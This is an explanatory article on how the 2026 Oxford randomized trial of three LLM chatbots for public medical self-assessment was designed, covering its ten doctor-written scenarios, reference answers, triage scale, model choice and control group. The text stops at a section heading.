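# How the Oxford randomized trial of chatbots for medical self-assessment was designed

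## The question the trial was built to answer

In February 2026, a team led by the University of Oxford published a randomized trial in *Nature Medicine* that tested whether chatbots help members of the public work out what might be wrong with them and where to go for care. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest user study of its kind. People who used a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than people who relied on their usual sources, and they named a fitting illness less often. The same chatbots did far better when the researchers gave them the full case description directly, naming a fitting illness in 94.9% of cases.

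### Symptoms, two decisions and a text box

The chatbots in the trial run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text that generate replies to what a user writes. Most of the training consists of predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Developers then train the model further to give useful answers. The model generates a reply one fragment at a time, computing each from the conversation up to that point. In a typed conversation about a medical problem, it therefore has only the words to work from. It cannot see that a patient's face has turned grey, and it cannot take into account that a headache came on suddenly if the user leaves that out.

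Medical self-assessment is people's own judgment of their symptoms before they see a professional. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP (general practitioner, the British term for a family doctor) on the trial team writes that the researchers asked participants two questions: what condition might explain the symptoms, and where should they seek help?

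Identifying a condition and deciding what to do about it are separate tasks, and a person can get one right without the other. Someone with the worst headache of their life can correctly go straight to the emergency department without having heard of a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Someone else may correctly guess that they have anemia and still not know whether it can wait until Monday. The course of action a person chooses is called the disposition, and in this trial it ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Under-triage means choosing care that is less urgent than the case needs, which can be fatal. Over-triage means choosing care that is more urgent than necessary, which takes up the patient's evening and hospital time that a sicker person could have used. Avoiding under-triage is not enough to make a chatbot useful, since one that told everyone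 to call an ambulance would do that.

### Why health services took an interest

People were asking chatbots health questions whether or not health services approved. ChatGPT alone receives more than 40 million a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. In January 2024 the World Health Organization listed five areas of health work for large multimodal models, which take in images and video as well as text. One was use by patients themselves, for instance to investigate symptoms, Medical Xpress (2024) reported. In its release on the trial, Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature Medicine*, described the idea that a person would make a preliminary assessment with an LLM, and perhaps manage the condition, before seeking out a clinician. Health authorities in several countries were considering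 chatbots as the first point of contact, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

The attraction is easiest to see in England, where the National Health Service (NHS) struggles to meet demand. Clow and Hope, in *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion*, estimate that 40% of people who go to a GP or an emergency department could have been treated effectively by another service. If that is roughly right, a tool that directed people correctly at the first step would relieve two of the most crowded parts of the system. The government's 10 Year Health Plan promised that the NHS's phone app would be "a full front door to the entire NHS" by 2028. Full Fact's *Is the government on track to make the NHS App* (2026) tracks that pledge. The app is to include an AI tool, My NHS GP, that directs people to self-care, a pharmacy, a health center or emergency care,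 according to the UK government's *Managing healthcare easy as online banking with revamped NHS App* (2025). That plan cannot have prompted the Oxford trial, because it came after the team had finished collecting data, but such a trial bears directly on decisions of this kind.

In July 2026 NHS England announced a faster rollout of My NHS GP, to more than 200,000 patients within a year and to every app user by April 2028. The evidence in its *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* is a pilot at one Sussex practice, where 29% fewer people queued on the phone and patient satisfaction held steady. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* noted that NHS England had not published how many patients took part, or whether demand had moved from the phone to online forms. The pilot's published figures also don't show whether patients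 were sent to the right service, because a phone queue gets shorter either way. The Oxford trial measured that directly, but for a different sort of tool. Its participants had to steer the conversation themselves, whereas My NHS GP asks patients a series of questions that adapt to their answers. NHS England did not say in its announcement whether an LLM runs My NHS GP.

### What exam scores leave open

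Much of the optimism about chatbots in medicine came from their exam scores. By 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could answer 90% of US medical licensing questions correctly, according to VentureBeat's report on the Oxford work. Such a score is evidence that a model has medical knowledge, and a model that has learned nothing about gallstones will not help a person who has them. But the writer of an exam question has already done most of the hard work by picking out the facts that matter, stating them in clinical language, leaving out nearly everything else and, usually, listing a few possible answers, one of which is right.

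A person at home has to do all of that unaided. They must notice which symptoms matter, find words for them, decide when they have said enough, read a reply that may mention several illnesses and several courses of action, and then pick. Some made-up numbers show how much can go missing. Suppose users convey enough detail in 70% of conversations, the model names the right illness in 95% of those, and users adopt the right suggestion in 60% of the cases where the model made it. The share of people who end up with the right answer is then

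0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 0.40.

Raising the 95% to 100% would increase the result only to 42%. Real conversations are less tidy than this calculation (a person might have known the answer all along), but it shows how users can get poor results from a chatbot with a near-perfect exam score, and why raising that score further might barely help them.

Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, suspected as much at the outset. "Medicine is messy, is incomplete; it's stochastic," he told the New York Times, in an article The Star reprinted as *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The GP who wrote for Gavi compared the exams to a driving theory test, which a person can pass without being able to drive.

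Exams also lack a comparison. Suppose researchers watched real people use a chatbot, and 60% chose the right place to go for care. That would be a good result if 30% of the same people would have chosen correctly with a search engine, but a bad one if 80% would have. To know whether a chatbot improves someone's decision, researchers would have to compare the decisions that person makes with and without it, and nobody can come to the same case fresh twice.

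### Random assignment, a control group and preregistration

The Oxford trial compared four groups, which trialists call arms. In each of three arms, participants used one particular chatbot. The fourth arm was the control group, whose members used whatever sources they would normally use at home. Comparing the chatbot arms with a control group keeps researchers from crediting a chatbot with what people would have managed anyway, or blaming it for poor results when the task was simply hard. Because the control group had its usual sources, the trial tested whether a chatbot improves on what people already do, not whether it is better than no help at all.

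This kind of comparison is only as reliable as the match between the groups. If the researchers had compared people who already consult chatbots with people who do not, the groups might have differed from the start in age, schooling, patience or medical knowledge. Random assignment uses a chance process to decide which arm each participant joins, with probabilities known in advance and results that nobody can predict. Alternating between arms or sorting people by date of birth is not random assignment. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the guidance to the standard checklist for reporting randomized trials, the main benefit of random assignment is that it removes selection bias and balances the groups on both known and unknown factors. It also lets researchers use probability theory to express how likely it is that a difference between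 the groups is due to chance.

In drug trials, random assignment often also helps researchers keep patients from knowing who got the real pill. This was not possible in the Oxford trial, because people know when they are typing to a chatbot. Random assignment balances groups only on average, so it needs many participants. Hopewell and colleagues consider simple randomization generally dependable in trials of several hundred people or more, and the Oxford trial had 1,298.

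Preregistration guards against a different weakness, the researchers' freedom to choose their measures and analyses after seeing the data. Before collecting data, they deposit a dated plan for what they will measure and how they will analyze it. Testing three chatbots against the control group on two questions makes six comparisons. If no chatbot made any difference, and each comparison had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, treating the six as independent (they are not quite, since they share a control group). A team free to decide afterwards which comparison was most important could then present a false alarm as its main finding. Preregistration leaves the 26% unchanged, but it fixes which comparisons count before anyone has seen the data, and readers can check the paper against the plan.

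The value of that check depends on how specific the plan was. Hopewell and colleagues warn that registry entries often leave key points of the method and analysis ambiguous, and they recommend publishing the full protocol as well. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) describe the Oxford trial as "a randomized preregistered study" in the subtitle of *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

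### The team, the money and the dates

Eleven people wrote the paper. The lead author, Andrew Bean, is a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, which studies the social effects of digital technology. Mahdi, an associate professor at the institute, runs its Reasoning with Machines Lab. The second author, Rebecca Payne, is a GP with posts at Oxford's department of primary care and at Bangor University, and was the study's lead medical practitioner. The other authors include Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer at Oxford's Institute of Biomedical Engineering, Aruna Ekanayaka, a doctor at Birmingham Children's Hospital, and three people from technology organizations.

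Two of those three, Rafael Mosquera-Gómez and Sara Hincapié, list MLCommons among their affiliations. MLCommons is a consortium that develops shared benchmarks for AI. Its working group on data-centric machine learning supported the team's use of Dynabench, an online platform where people interact with models and researchers collect the results.

The trial's funding came mainly from Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online research, and from an Oxford Internet Institute program on AI and government funded by a German foundation, the Dieter Schwarz Stiftung. The Royal Society, UK Research and Innovation and the National Institute for Health Research gave further support. Bean and colleagues state that the funders had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. This matters most for Prolific, which stands to gain if AI developers start testing their products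 on people.

The team ran the study in late 2024 with chatbots that were state of the art at the time, according to Science News. A preprint (a version released before journal review) followed in April 2025 under a different title from the final paper's, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, which also appears on AlphaNeural's mirror of the study's dataset page. *Nature Medicine* published the final paper on 9 February 2026. Readers may see both titles because the University of Oxford used the preprint's title for the journal article in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*.

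By the time of publication, OpenAI had phased out the model the team tested. A company spokesperson told the New York Times that its current models are significantly better at health questions and cited internal data on their error rates. That may well be true, but the data again measure only the model. The GP on the team, writing for Gavi, replied that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

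### The design in steps

1. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a patient's symptoms, medical history and daily life, and fixed the reference answers in advance: a list of relevant conditions and the right disposition.
2. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK online and assigned them at random to GPT-4o (from OpenAI), Llama 3 (from Meta), Command R+ (from Cohere) or the control group.
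3. Participants treated a scenario as their own case and consulted the chatbot, or their usual sources, as they saw fit. Those with a chatbot had to use it at least once.
4. They then named the condition or conditions they suspected and chose a disposition.
5. The researchers scored these responses against the reference answers and compared the chatbot arms with the control group.
6. They gave the same scenarios straight to the chatbots with no participant in between (the model-alone test), compared the results with scores on medical exam questions, and had a second LLM play the patient (a simulated patient).
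7. They read through a sample of the conversations to find out where information went missing.

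## Writing the ten scenarios and fixing the right answers

Doctors fixed the right answers in advance, and the trial scored every response against them. If the doctors misjudged a case or left out something a participant needed, that participant could reason well and still be marked wrong.

Researchers call such a written case a vignette, and for more than a decade they have used vignettes to test symptom checkers, the websites and apps that suggest illnesses and a level of care from a person's symptoms. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers and Diagnostic Decision Support*, trace the usual method to a 2015 study by Semigran and colleagues, who took 45 cases from textbooks and other medical sources. Two physicians decided how urgent each case was, and a researcher entered every case into each symptom checker. Most later teams copied this method with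 small changes. The Oxford team kept the written case and the doctors' answer, but gave the case to a member of the public, who had to describe it to a chatbot.

### Two groups of doctors

Three doctors developed the ten scenarios and agreed on the right disposition for each. Four other doctors separately listed the illnesses that could explain the symptoms. Those lists supplied the relevant conditions, and a participant who named any one of them counted as correct. (VentureBeat gives a shorter version, in which one team of physicians settled both answers unanimously.)

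Using different doctors to write the scenarios and set the answers guards against a mistake that the writer can hardly see. A doctor writing a case about gallstones already knows the diagnosis, so every line will seem to point to it. If another doctor who has only the text thinks of a stomach ulcer, then an ulcer is a reasonable answer to the case as written, even if the writer didn't intend it, and a participant who suggests it hasn't answered wrongly.

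The choice of answer key can change a result noticeably. In *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes*, El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022) started with 139 vignettes that already had diagnoses and a triage level attached. They asked three independent GPs to work out their own answers from the texts, then merged the two sets. The symptom checker under test scored significantly better against the merged answers than against the original ones, although its output was the same. *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* separated the roles further. Different groups of GPs wrote its 72 cases on reproductive health, entered them into the tool and classified them, and the classifying panel had never seen the cases before.

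In the Oxford trial, only the conditions had this kind of independent reading. The doctors who wrote each case also set its disposition. For urgency, Kopka and Feufel recommend two panels of physicians who rate the cases independently and then discuss disagreements until they reach consensus. By that standard, the disposition is the weaker of the trial's two reference answers.

### What went into a scenario

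Public accounts of the trial name six of the ten conditions. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) lists the common cold, anemia and gallstones, and AAP's *Not a real doctor* adds pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The sixth is subarachnoid hemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed. Because the conditions vary so much in seriousness, a participant who always chose the hospital or always chose to wait would get some cases wrong. All ten scenarios are in the team's public dataset, HELPMed, according to AlphaNeural's copy of the dataset page.

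Some of the background details pointed to the wrong answer. Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, studied twelve of the participants' conversations, drawn from two scenarios. One participant wrote as a 26-year-old new mother who was exhausted all the time and out of breath after minor effort. She had almost fainted that day, and a friend thought she looked pale and irritable and might have postnatal depression. This is probably the trial's anemia case. The friend's guess sounds sensible and explains the tiredness and irritability, but not the pallor or breathlessness.

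### The student with a headache

VentureBeat describes another scenario, in which a 20-year-old engineering student develops a crippling headache on a night out with friends. Looking down is painful. He drinks regularly, shares an apartment with six friends and has just finished some stressful exams.

The most important facts are the speed of onset and the pain on looking down. A headache that reaches full force within seconds or a minute is the classic warning sign of a subarachnoid hemorrhage. Pain on looking down helps distinguish a hemorrhage from a hangover, which doesn't usually cause it. In a hemorrhage, the escaped blood irritates the membranes that cover the brain and spinal cord, so the neck stiffens and hurts when it bends forward.

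The rest of the story offers more ordinary explanations. The drinking suggests a hangover, the exams suggest a tension headache, and the crowded apartment suggests a virus going round. The apartment could also point to meningitis (an infection of the same membranes), which spreads among young people who live close together and also stiffens the neck. A participant who decided it was meningitis would have missed the hemorrhage but would still have had good reason to go to the hospital at once.

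The reference condition was subarachnoid hemorrhage, and the reference disposition was, in VentureBeat's words, an "immediate visit to the ER." No doctor could confirm the hemorrhage from the text alone, since that takes a scan or other tests. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, point out that most vignettes describe a new complaint, for which more than one answer may be defensible until test results come in. A list of relevant conditions allows for this better than a single diagnosis would.

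### Five levels of care

Participants chose the disposition from a five-point scale. Together, Scimex and VentureBeat name four levels: self-care, a GP, the emergency department and an ambulance. The fifth is probably urgent care, which in the UK falls between a GP appointment and the emergency department. The levels mean roughly the following.

| Disposition | What it means in the UK |
|---|---|
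| Self-care | Managing at home, perhaps with something from a pharmacy |
| GP | An ordinary appointment with a family doctor, often days or weeks away |
| Urgent care (probable) | Care the same day or soon after, for a problem that can't wait but doesn't threaten life |
| Emergency department | Going straight to the hospital department known in Britain as A&E (accident and emergency) |
| Ambulance | Calling 999, so that treatment can begin before the patient reaches the hospital |

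VentureBeat's "ER" could mean either of the last two rows. The difference matters for a student with a bleed in his head, because he might collapse in the taxi. But a participant who chose the wrong one of the two would still have understood that he needed emergency care.

A single scale of this sort also combines how soon a person needs care with where they should get it. Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues (2022), in *Online Symptom Checkers*, treat urgency and setting separately, and they warn that advice suited to one health system may be unrealistic in another. Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, had clinicians agree on dispositions using summaries from NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the NHS, and found that tools built outside the UK did not always follow that guidance. A team repeating the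 Oxford trial in the United States could probably reuse the lists of conditions, but it would have to set the dispositions again for the US health system.

### How often doctors agree on urgency

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 50 clinicians sorted 112 written psychiatric cases into four levels of urgency, with five to eight ratings per case. Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level 63.1% of the time. Psychiatric urgency is hard to judge because blood tests and scans rarely settle it, but someone reading a vignette about chest pain at home also lacks test results.

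Other groups have found similar or worse agreement. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, raters sorted 30 written cases into four levels using a version of the South African Triage Scale meant for use before patients reach the hospital. Nine cases received all four levels, and only three drew complete agreement. A single stray rating can widen a case's spread, so the figure of nine may overstate the disagreement. In *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool*, two ophthalmologists rating the urgency of eye problems reached a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Medical students and junior doctors in *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana* did not always agree even with themselves, repeating their own earlier rating 74% of the time and coming within one level of it 97% of the time.

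The three Oxford doctors did agree on every disposition. How much that tells us depends on how they got there. Suppose that for a typical case each doctor has a 75% chance of choosing one level and a 25% chance of choosing the level next to it. Two doctors working independently would then agree

0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 0.63

of the time, which is close to what Weilnhammer and colleagues observed. Three would all agree

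0.75³ + 0.25³ ≈ 0.44

of the time. Three doctors in a discussion can of course reach agreement on every case, and if they can still edit the text, they can also remove whatever was dividing them. Editing makes the case clearer for everybody who reads it afterwards. Talking a colleague round doesn't, and a fourth doctor who came to that case fresh would still match the agreed answer only 75% of the time.

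Bean and colleagues report that chatbots given the full scenarios chose the doctors' disposition in 56.3% of cases. The corresponding figure for conditions was 94.9%. Chatbot errors may explain much of that gap, but some of it could come from cases on which competent doctors would also have disagreed. Testing a few doctors who hadn't seen the ten scenarios would show how much.

The comparison between the arms is safer, because the same answers were used to score all four. A doubtful answer would not by itself make a chatbot look worse than a search engine, though it could hide a benefit. If two of the ten dispositions were so debatable that good advice did not raise scores on them, a chatbot that raised scores by ten points on the other eight would show a gain of only eight points overall.

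### One right disposition or an acceptable range

The trial accepted any illness on a scenario's list of conditions, but only one disposition per scenario. Painter and colleagues argue for accepting a range of dispositions. In their example, a patient has ear pain and the reference answer is to see a GP within three weeks, but a symptom checker recommends seeing a pharmacist within one week. Strict scoring would mark this wrong, although the advice is probably safe and makes reasonable use of the health service.

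Accepting a range of answers rewards hedging unless the range is limited. If the Oxford team had accepted the level on either side of the reference answer, a participant could have chosen the middle of the five levels every time, without reading the scenarios, and been right on every case except those that called for self-care or an ambulance.

Weilnhammer and colleagues had a neater method, which accepted more than one answer only where clinicians were really divided. They called a case "clear" if at least 75% of the clinicians who rated it chose the same level, and they accepted only that level for those 62 cases. Another 48 were "edge" cases, where at most one rating fell outside two neighboring levels, and they accepted either of those levels. They left two cases that fitted neither description out of this analysis. The method needs several independent ratings per scenario, which would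 have taken little work for ten scenarios.

A simpler option is a three-level scale of emergency, non-emergency and self-care, which Kopka and Feufel suggest so that researchers can compare studies across health systems. It would merge the emergency department with the ambulance, removing the ambiguity over the student's headache. But it would also merge routine appointments with same-day ones, so a person with pneumonia who booked to see the GP in two weeks could score as correct. Kopka and Feufel therefore also suggest repeating the analysis with finer categories to see whether the result holds. The Oxford team's five levels allow both analyses, because researchers can merge levels after collecting the data but can't split them.

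### Ten scenarios or many

Ten scenarios is a small number compared with the minimum of 45 that Kopka and Feufel recommend for testing symptom checkers. They acknowledge that they chose this figure for practical reasons. Other teams have managed 45 cases, one person can enter that many, and there is no evidence on the best number. Studies have used anywhere from 3 to 400 cases, according to *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy*.

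Their advice is for testing software, where adding a case takes a few minutes of typing. In a trial with people, each added scenario leaves fewer participants for the others. Amelung and colleagues put the HELPMed dataset at 1,800 conversations across three chatbots and ten scenarios, an average of 60 for each pairing of chatbot and scenario. With 45 scenarios, the average would have been about 13. If half the participants in a pairing answered correctly, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way with 60 conversations, and about 27 with 13. The roughly 970 people in the chatbot arms had about two conversations each on average, so the press release on Nature Asia is misleading when it describes every participant as receiving ten scenarios.

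The ten scenarios allow a fairly close look at each case but a much weaker generalization to illness at large, and more participants would not have helped with the generalization. One odd scenario can move the overall average by up to ten points. Kopka and Feufel (2024), in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, checked 45 vignettes to see whether people who got a given case right also tended to do well on others of the same urgency. For six of the 45, people who got the case right tended to do worse on the others. At that rate, a set of ten would contain one or two such cases. The researchers then cut their set by 40%, keeping the most predictive vignettes, and most scores on the smaller set closely tracked those on the full set. A small set can therefore work well, but they had to test the full set first to know which vignettes to keep.

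The 45 vignettes in that study reflected the symptoms that people enter into symptom checkers, and only two were emergencies. At least two of the Oxford team's ten scenarios, the hemorrhage and the pulmonary embolism, are life-threatening. This higher share of emergencies is sensible for a trial concerned with safety, because researchers would learn very little about how people handle emergencies from two cases in 45. But it also means that the average over the ten scenarios doesn't estimate how often people go wrong with their ordinary complaints.

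### Textbook wording and patients' own words

Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist at the University of North Carolina, told VentureBeat that the trial's prompts were "textbook" but that life and people are not. Painter and colleagues have the same worry about most vignettes, because doctors describe symptoms differently from patients and their training draws them towards the typical form of a disease. One of the 2015 vignettes, for example, describes a woman whose cough is "productive of green, purulent sputum", a phrase few people would use about themselves.

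In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of cases affects results. They collected two weeks of posts from a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms and doctors reply. From these they drew 45 cases at random, within quotas that matched the symptoms people bring to symptom checkers, and changed almost nothing beyond typing errors and units. Two physicians set the right level of urgency for each case. The team then compared how laypeople, symptom checkers and five LLMs available in 2023 performed on these cases and on the 45 cases from 2015.

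| Share judged correctly | 2015 vignettes | Patients' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, all cases | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Laypeople, self-care cases | 46.7% | 34.6% |
| Symptom checkers, all cases | 48.9% | 67.8% |
| LLMs, all cases | 57.8% | 67.6% |
| LLMs, self-care cases | 18.7% | 6.2% |

The symptom checkers and the LLMs both did better overall on the patients' posts than on the 2015 vignettes, although one might expect tidy vignettes to be easier. The ranking of the LLMs also changed. Llama 2 came last of the five on the vignettes and second on the posts. The cause of these changes is harder to identify, because the two sets differ in their illnesses and balance of urgency as well as their wording. One-third of the 2015 vignettes were emergencies.

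The posts had also been filtered. Kopka and colleagues reviewed 526 and rejected 423, some of them for giving too little detail, such as a single sentence about a sore foot. That was reasonable, because no physician could have set an answer for such a post, but people do write to chatbots like that. One conversation that Amelung and colleagues reprint begins "I have a pain in my tummy".

The Oxford design has an advantage over most vignette studies because participants wrote to the chatbot themselves. The scenarios could be complete and orderly, since the vagueness came from the participants' own messages. El-Osta and colleagues had found that when six people entered the same vignettes into the same symptom checker, the triage advice they received agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48. Such variation between users is a nuisance in a study of software, but the Oxford trial was set up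 to measure its consequences.

### What a written case cannot supply

Assessing a written scenario is easier than assessing your own illness in one way and harder in another. Participants reading about the student's headache learn that it hurts to look down, which a real patient might never have tried. But they don't feel the pain and can judge its severity only from the text. The Star notes the made-up scenarios as a limitation of the trial. Volkheimer's remark that someone in blinding pain wouldn't write a good prompt suggests that real patients might do worse, but a frightened person might also take more trouble than a volunteer, so it is unclear which way the scenarios skew the results.

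Follow-up questions are a more definite problem. A doctor who heard about the headache might ask whether light hurts the student's eyes. If the scenario doesn't say, the participant has to guess or ignore the question, and Kopka and Feufel report that laypeople testing symptom checkers do both. This probably had little effect on the trial, because its chatbots seldom asked questions. Amelung and colleagues rarely saw one ask targeted questions in the twelve conversations they studied. A chatbot that questioned people as a good doctor does would much sooner ask about something the scenario doesn't cover, so a trial that used these scenarios might not show that its questions made it safer.

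El-Osta and colleagues conclude that vignettes are "inherently limited" as a test of symptom checkers, and they recommend studies with real patients. In Imperial College London's *Study calls for improved methods of testing AI symptom checkers*, Austen El-Osta said, "The current use of vignettes isn't serving the industry or the consumer." But using real patients would have made the Oxford team's question harder to answer. No two patients have quite the same illness, so the trial arms would not have faced identical cases, and many people who feel unwell at home never get a diagnosis to score against. Researchers also cannot ethically leave somebody with a brain bleed without help to find out whether a chatbot sends them to the hospital.

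Kopka and colleagues warn that LLMs may have trained on published vignettes and their answers, or may find them through a web search. The Oxford scenarios are public, so anyone who reuses them now has to check for this, because it could partly explain a newer model's good results on the full texts. A participant's loose retelling would be harder for the model to recognize.

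## Choosing the chatbots, the control group and the participants

The team had to decide what participants would consult after reading about the student's headache. Testing a single chatbot would have given the most precise result for that chatbot but no information about any other. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), four of whom later worked on the Oxford trial, had 1,500 people converse with 21 LLMs to learn which replies different people prefer. Dividing the trial's 1,800 chatbot conversations among 21 models would have left about 86 per model, with eight or nine for each scenario. The team chose three models, with 600 conversations each.

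### GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+

According to VentureBeat, the team picked GPT-4o for its popularity, Llama 3 for its open weights and Command R+ for its ability to look things up.

Popularity is a sensible reason to choose a chatbot for a trial about the general public, since most people will use one they have heard of. OpenAI developed GPT-4o for ChatGPT and released it in May 2024, according to TechTarget's *GPT-4o vs. GPT-4*, so it was about half a year old when the trial ran.

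Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to compute its replies. When a company publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and keep an unchanged copy, so other researchers can send it the same messages years later. GPT-4o is the only one of the trial's three models that outsiders cannot preserve this way, so researchers depend on OpenAI for access to it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, four days after the trial's publication, but made no change for software developers at that time. In September 2025, Cohere deprecated the April 2024 version of Command R+, which means that it advised customers to move to another model. But Command R+ has open weights, as Maginative's *Cohere Unveils Command R+* notes, so copies can remain usable after Cohere stops supporting it.

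Chatbots can look things up through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software turns the user's message into a search and adds passages from the matching documents to the text the model receives before it replies. This can give the model facts that it never learned in training, including more recent ones.

Command R+ doesn't search the web by default. According to Cohere's *Introduction to RAG*, whether the model retrieves information depends on the mode in which a developer calls it, and the web is only one of the sources a developer can connect. Cohere's sample code turns on web search with a single line. VentureBeat says Command R+ can search the open web, but public accounts of the trial don't make clear whether the team turned that feature on. If the team left it off, Command R+ answered from its training alone, like the other two.

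Retrieval may not have mattered much. The trial's conditions, such as gallstones and pneumonia, appear many times in any large model's training data. Its results also depend on what the user types. If someone with gallstones doesn't mention where the pain is, the search will return pages about stomach pain in general, which won't help the model identify gallstones.

Lumley (2026), a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, gives a different reason in *Medical chatbots*, writing that the team chose these three because they recognized the medical situation in nearly every case when given all the information. If the team had tried many models on the ten scenarios and kept the best, the choice would have depended partly on luck, and the chosen models' scores on those scenarios would look a little too good. VentureBeat's account is more specific and better explains why the selection included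 Command R+, a business product that few members of the public would have heard of.

Because the models differ in many ways at once, the trial can't show which feature of a model matters. If the Command R+ arm had done best, the cause might equally have been retrieval, the length of its replies or something in its training. The mix of models is better suited to showing that a problem is general, because a weakness found in models from three companies is unlikely to be one company's mistake.

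### Reaching the models through Dynabench

Participants used the model behind ChatGPT, although news reports often say they used ChatGPT itself. According to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, the team reached the models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. Participants typed into a page that the researchers controlled. The researchers' software sent each message to the model and displayed its reply, and the researchers could keep a copy of every conversation.

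The page ran on Dynabench, which suited the Oxford team because it works in an ordinary web browser and Kirk and colleagues had already built a chat page on it for their 21 models. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues' *Dynabench* describes the platform's original purpose, which was to have people try to write examples that a model would get wrong but another person would get right. Facebook announced the platform in September 2020 (Meta AI, *Introducing Dynabench*), though MLCommons, which later took it over, dates the launch to 2018.

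According to MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, Max Bartolo co-leads the MLCommons working group that runs Dynabench and also leads a team at Cohere that works on the Command models. Cohere is one of the companies in the trial, but Bartolo is not an author of the trial, and the results gave Cohere nothing it could use to promote its models.

Participants who use a model through an API don't get quite the same chatbot as people who use the company's app. In their apps, companies usually start each conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the one in the apps for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It supplies current information and encourages certain behaviors, such as discussing topics factually, and Anthropic's updates to it do not apply to the API. The model can also differ. In an August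 entry in its *Changelog*, OpenAI offered developers the latest model from ChatGPT but recommended a different one, GPT-5.6 Sol, for their own products.

The Decoder reports that the Oxford team gave the models no system instructions, which can greatly affect how a model deals with users. A health service that built its own chatbot would certainly write some, and might tell the model to ask when and how quickly the pain began before giving any advice. The trial therefore provides little evidence about chatbots carefully set up for medical use. Its setup is closer to the general-purpose apps that most people have on their phones, because a prompt of the kind Anthropic describes contains little that would make a chatbot question users as a triage nurse would.

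Adding instructions would have created other problems. Kirk and colleagues told their models to reply in at most 50 words, to keep length from swaying ratings and participants from tiring. In a medical trial, a limit like that could make a chatbot leave out a warning that a participant needed. If the Oxford team had written a good medical prompt and the chatbots had still failed, critics could have blamed the prompt.

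An API also lets researchers request the same version of the model each time and start each conversation with no history. A company can change its app during a trial, so that later participants use a different product from earlier ones, and the app may draw on a user's earlier conversations.

The Decoder adds that the team tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, and did not prompt the models it used to reason step by step. These methods help most when a model has the facts and must interpret them. They can't supply a symptom that the user never mentioned, though a model that reasons for longer might ask about it.

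### What the control group was free to use

The team told members of the control group to use "any methods they would typically employ at home," as quoted by VentureBeat, and to treat the scenario "as though they had encountered it at home," according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) lists internet searches, personal experience and the NHS website among their sources, and Blackburn's *Bot-ched advice* (2025) mentions asking friends. Science News reports that most used a search engine. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* says the whole group did, which leaves out anyone who simply thought about the case and answered.

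The team could have given the control group other instructions, and each would have answered a different question.

| Instruction to the control group | What a comparison with the chatbot arms estimates |
|---|---|
| Consult nothing | Whether a chatbot improves on people's own judgment |
| Use a search engine | Whether a chatbot is better than searching |
| Use whatever you would use at home (the trial's choice) | Whether giving people a chatbot improves on their present habits |

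The measured benefit of a chatbot depends on the control group. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of people choose the right disposition with nothing to consult, and 44% do so with either a search engine or a chatbot. Researchers would correctly find that chatbots raise good decisions by 14 percentage points compared with no help, but not at all compared with usual sources.

Commentators have sometimes confused using one's usual sources with having no help. Lumley writes that the chatbots did no worse than "unaided lay people," but the control group could use the internet. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, calls the advice from chatbots "substantially better than nothing." That may be right, and the trial can't contradict it, because it had no group without help. But usual sources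 are the more useful comparison for a health service deciding whether to recommend chatbots, because nearly everyone who can open a chatbot can also open a search engine.

The instruction also gave the control group the advantage of familiarity, which has little to do with the quality of search engines. Its members chose their own tools, and people tend to choose what they know how to use, whereas participants in the other arms were randomly assigned a chatbot. In the late 2023 survey by Kirk and colleagues, only 28% of participants called themselves very familiar with LLMs, and 10% were not familiar with them at all. Some of the control group's lead in naming conditions could therefore come from years of practice at looking things up, and that lead might shrink as people get used to chatbots.

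### Chatbots and AI summaries in the control group

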